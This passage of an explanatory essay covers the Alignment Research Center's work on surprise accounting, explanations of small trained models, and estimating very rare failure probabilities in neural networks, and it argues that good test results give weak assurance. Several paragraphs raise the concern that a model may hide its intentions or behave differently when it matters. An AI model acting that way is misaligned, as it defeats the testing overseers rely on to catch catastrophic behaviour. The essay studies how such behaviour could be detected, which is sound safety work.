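ARC also grades explanations by *surprise accounting*, which counts in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking the sign of a weight adds one bit, since either sign was possible. Finding two numbers equal to one part in 2¹¹ adds eleven. The explanation of the 10-parameter model comes to about 40 bits. ARC regards a model as fully understood when this total does not exceed the bits of selection that training put into the model. It considers 40 bits of selection plausible for this model but has not measured the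 amount. Checking region by region would fail this test on deeper models, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

The 432-parameter model shows that an explanation can be convincing without giving an estimate of accuracy. ARC found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more help to compute the maximum with one number left out. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the trained model has only 16 neurons, and most of the 11 that ARC has not explained have dense connections. ARC's explanation can't be used to derive the trained model's 95.3% accuracy. Sampling gets within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy in 10,000 runs, and ARC would consider matching that by analysis a major breakthrough.

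A single close estimate could be luck, so ARC proposes adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Training new models from different seeds would be a better test but would take more compute.

In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reader claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter model from its weights. The reader's AI-written summary gives 0.953019 for both the calculated accuracy and the accuracy measured by sampling. Two independent results would rarely agree that closely unless the sample had roughly 10¹¹ inputs. Both figures may therefore have come from the same inputs, in which case the calculation would be a breakdown of the sampled errors and not a prediction of them. Outsiders cannot check this because the code is private.

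### Trusting an estimate that nobody can check

Suppose an estimator does well on every network where people can measure the answer. A natural reason to trust its estimate of a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in a large trained model is induction over problems, meaning that a method with a long record of success will probably succeed again. People trust heuristic arguments in number theory partly for this reason.

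If an estimator is accurate on all 300 networks in a test, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of networks drawn in the same way. This confidence does not extend to the cases that matter most, which are drawn differently. They involve rarer events, larger models, and possibly a model that hides its intentions.

The experiments already give reasons not to extrapolate too far. Hilton recalls that a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the logits did not capture the tails, where the rare events are. Cumulant propagation was the best method at probabilities 100 times below 1/N, but not at around 10,000 times below. A milder extrapolation worked better when Wu and Hilton tuned importance sampling on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ and then used it on rarer ones. It beat the alternatives there, though they expected that tuning on rarer tokens would have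 helped.

Induction over problems is also in tension with ARC's own rule that a mechanistic estimator may not assume that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. Someone who trusts the estimator because of its test results is assuming that untested networks resemble tested ones. This doesn't break ARC's rule, which covers only the estimator's own inferences. But if the worry is that a model behaves differently when it matters, good results on harmless models are weak reassurance.

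The alternative is to trust an estimate because of how it was derived. Suppose a detector reads 60 fair coin flips in three blocks of 20 and returns 1 only if every flip is heads. Each block is all heads with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The blocks share no flips, so these probabilities multiply, and the detector returns 1 with probability exactly 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. This is too rare to confirm by sampling, but no sample is needed because the multiplication is valid however small the probability is.

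For a trained network, however, independence is usually just presumed until someone finds a link. An overlooked link may affect only the rare cases. The argument about the fifteen balls on the pool table also looked structurally sound, but it gave the wrong size for a bias too small for any feasible simulation to detect.

A small doubt about an argument can matter more than the estimate it produces. If there is a 1% chance that the three conditions share a hidden cause that triggers them all once in a billion inputs, the overall probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹¹, ten million times the calculated 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions more precisely would not help. Someone would have to reduce the 1%, by examining how the conditions get their inputs or by searching for inputs that trigger two of them together.

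Tests can show that an estimator's assumptions hold in networks of a certain kind at probabilities large enough to measure. Only an argument about the network can give a reason to expect them to hold at smaller probabilities, and ARC does not yet have such arguments for trained networks beyond a few tiny models. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. Even that guarantee would allow a large relative error on a very rare event, because a squared error that is small compared with sampling's can still be far larger than 10⁻¹⁸.

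Parulekar and Liu accordingly describe their method's results as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as a certificate of safety. A proof would be a certificate and would need no track record. But a proof that a model is right at least 99% of the time still allows up to one failure in a hundred, which is 10¹⁶ times the probability in ARC's example.
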